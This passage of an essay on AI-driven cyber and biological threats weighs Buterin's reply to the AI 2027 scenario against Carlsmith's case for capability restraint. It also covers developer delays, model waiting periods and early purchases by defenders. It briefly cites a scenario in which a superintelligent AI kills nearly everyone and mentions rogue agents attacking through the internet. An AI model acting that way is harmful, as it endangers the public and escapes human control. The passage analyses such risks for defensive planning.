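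Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a more hopeful answer in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a superintelligent AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

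Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. He estimates a factor of 3 for telling people immediately that they are infected, and 1.5 for strengthening the immune system in the airways. Multiplied together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 other people in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring that to one or fewer and the disease would stop spreading. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are already in place.

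These measures would avoid the biggest problem in the vaccine column, because a filter installed in advance works from the first day of an outbreak, while the vaccine is at least 191 days away. Like the pump controllers, the filters would need budgets, factories and technicians, but for millions of buildings. Buterin acknowledges that many of the proposals seem unrealistic to carry out quickly in today's world, but argues that they become realistic if the world advances as fast as it does in the scenario.

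That is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it gives defenders less reassurance about the period before AI has transformed manufacturing. Robots that could fit the filters would come from factories that don't exist yet, while a rogue agent working through the internet needs no factories to use its new abilities. Buterin's reply is stronger for biological weapons, because an attacker planning one also has physical work to do.

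Buterin partly agrees with Lahav about software. A superintelligent tool for finding bugs would help attackers a great deal if they were the only ones who had it. But once developers had such tools too, they could find nearly all the bugs in a program before releasing it. The table suggests that this would help new software first. The old controllers in the water plant would keep their bugs until someone replaced them.

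Buterin argues that defence fails when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so AI should spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power. But the more widely it spreads, the sooner attackers get it, which shortens the defenders' head start. Restricting a new model gives large defenders time to patch important software, while a small water utility may get no help until the model is public. Giving early access to many defenders, including small ones in other countries, would partly address both concerns, though each additional user makes a leak more likely.

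### What slowing AI down can buy

If the head start is too short, slowing AI development could lengthen it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this capability restraint. He is mainly concerned with giving researchers time to make AI itself safe, but a slowdown could also give people time to replace controllers.

A company that is ahead can slow down without anyone else's agreement, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but this gains only as much time as the lead. A developer 93 days ahead of the best open model could use all 93 days and still not have time to install controllers from a warehouse. A lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers would be enough for that work, but not for the 779 days needed when no controllers are in stock.

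In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of this kind. It had put off pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down at this stage, but rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

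The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Three days is less than half the time the hospital in the earlier example waits for a maintenance window.

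The six weeks may also prevent a theft of the model that would immediately end the head start. This estimate leaves out that benefit.

Waiting before using each new model has a larger effect, because it slows the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

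Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delay is this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. They point out that this is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped slower development could provide.

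A delay of 126 days would still be useful. It is about two-thirds of the time the utility needs to install controllers from stock, and the server programme would finish with a month to spare. But all these estimates come from one model with very uncertain inputs, and they apply to AI much more capable than an attacker would need to exploit an old pump controller.

Delaying a model can shorten defenders' head start rather than lengthen it. Suppose the leading company delays a model by 42 days while open-weight developers carry on. Defenders get the new capability that much later, but attackers get it when they would have anyway, so a 64-day head start would shrink to 22 days. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because defenders might use a rival company's model in the meantime. Such a delay could slow programmes that need the new model, but not those that need only money and technicians.

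Finishing the model and giving it to defenders first avoids this problem, because the company delays only everyone else's access. But other developers can still catch up, and the company has to keep the model secure.

Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on collective restraint, in which several companies or countries slow down together. A country may well hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, although people often assume that each would prefer to race whatever the others did. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could build superintelligence. If one country races and wins, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If it holds back and its rival wins, the chance is 60%, so it has a reason to race against a rival that is racing. If neither races, the chance is 10%, so racing against a rival that holds back would add 40 percentage points to the risk.

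The numbers are invented, and a government that didn't believe in the danger would race anyway. But the example shows that an agreement might be stable once each side trusted the other to keep it. Building that trust is difficult and, judging by the history of treaties, could take years. Carlsmith is more optimistic about national than international regulation, and worries that an international scheme could concentrate power in too few hands.

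Many people who build AI want this option to exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their reasons for buying time include developing security measures. Lifland wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making superintelligence safe may take many years.

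Even a two-year slowdown would do little to protect the pump controllers if the utility spent it waiting for someone else to act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about AI companies to Fortune (2026) in September, after an earlier change of pace at Anthropic. He called the change a good first step but said companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

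### Starting the slow steps first

Defenders can find the latest safe starting date by estimating when attackers will have a capability and subtracting the length of the defence programme. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model in Raschka's comparison, came out on 9 November 2026. If open models match it in 93 days, attackers will have an equivalent by about 10 February 2027. A utility that wanted new controllers in place by then would have had to start around 23 December 2024, even with AI doing its share of the work ten times faster. If the utility starts in December 2026, it will finish in early 2029.

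Defenders should therefore start with the steps that will take longest, rather than the ones AI can speed up most. A utility should ask for the money and order the controllers before it spends months perfecting its software inventory. A health ministry should build trial networks and agree emergency protocols before it buys a faster tool for designing vaccines, since the design took Moderna only two days.

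Falling prices strengthen this argument. At Epoch AI's rate, a code search that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year, and a better model might find more. Waiting a year to order a transformer brings no such benefit, and the queue may be longer by then. Defenders still need to search their most exposed software now, because attackers can search it too. But they can postpone some of the less urgent searches with little harm, and spend the money on things that take years to arrive.

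Starting early means acting on forecasts that may be wrong. The least risky steps to bring forward are those that would be useful anyway or that defenders can easily reverse. Defenders can list a plant's controllers without committing to replace them. Agreeing a trial protocol wastes little effort if no outbreak comes. A deposit may reserve a place in a factory's queue for much less than the price of the equipment.

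Buying equipment ahead of time can also be cheaper than it looks. Suppose the 60 controllers cost $10,000 each, or $600,000 in total, and the utility would have to replace them in two years anyway. If borrowing costs 5% a year, buying them now costs about $60,000 extra. If the new controllers would prevent an attack that caused $10 million of damage, the early purchase would pay for itself even if the chance of that attack in those two years were only 0.6%. This calculation leaves out storage and the risk that the equipment will be out of date before anyone installs it.
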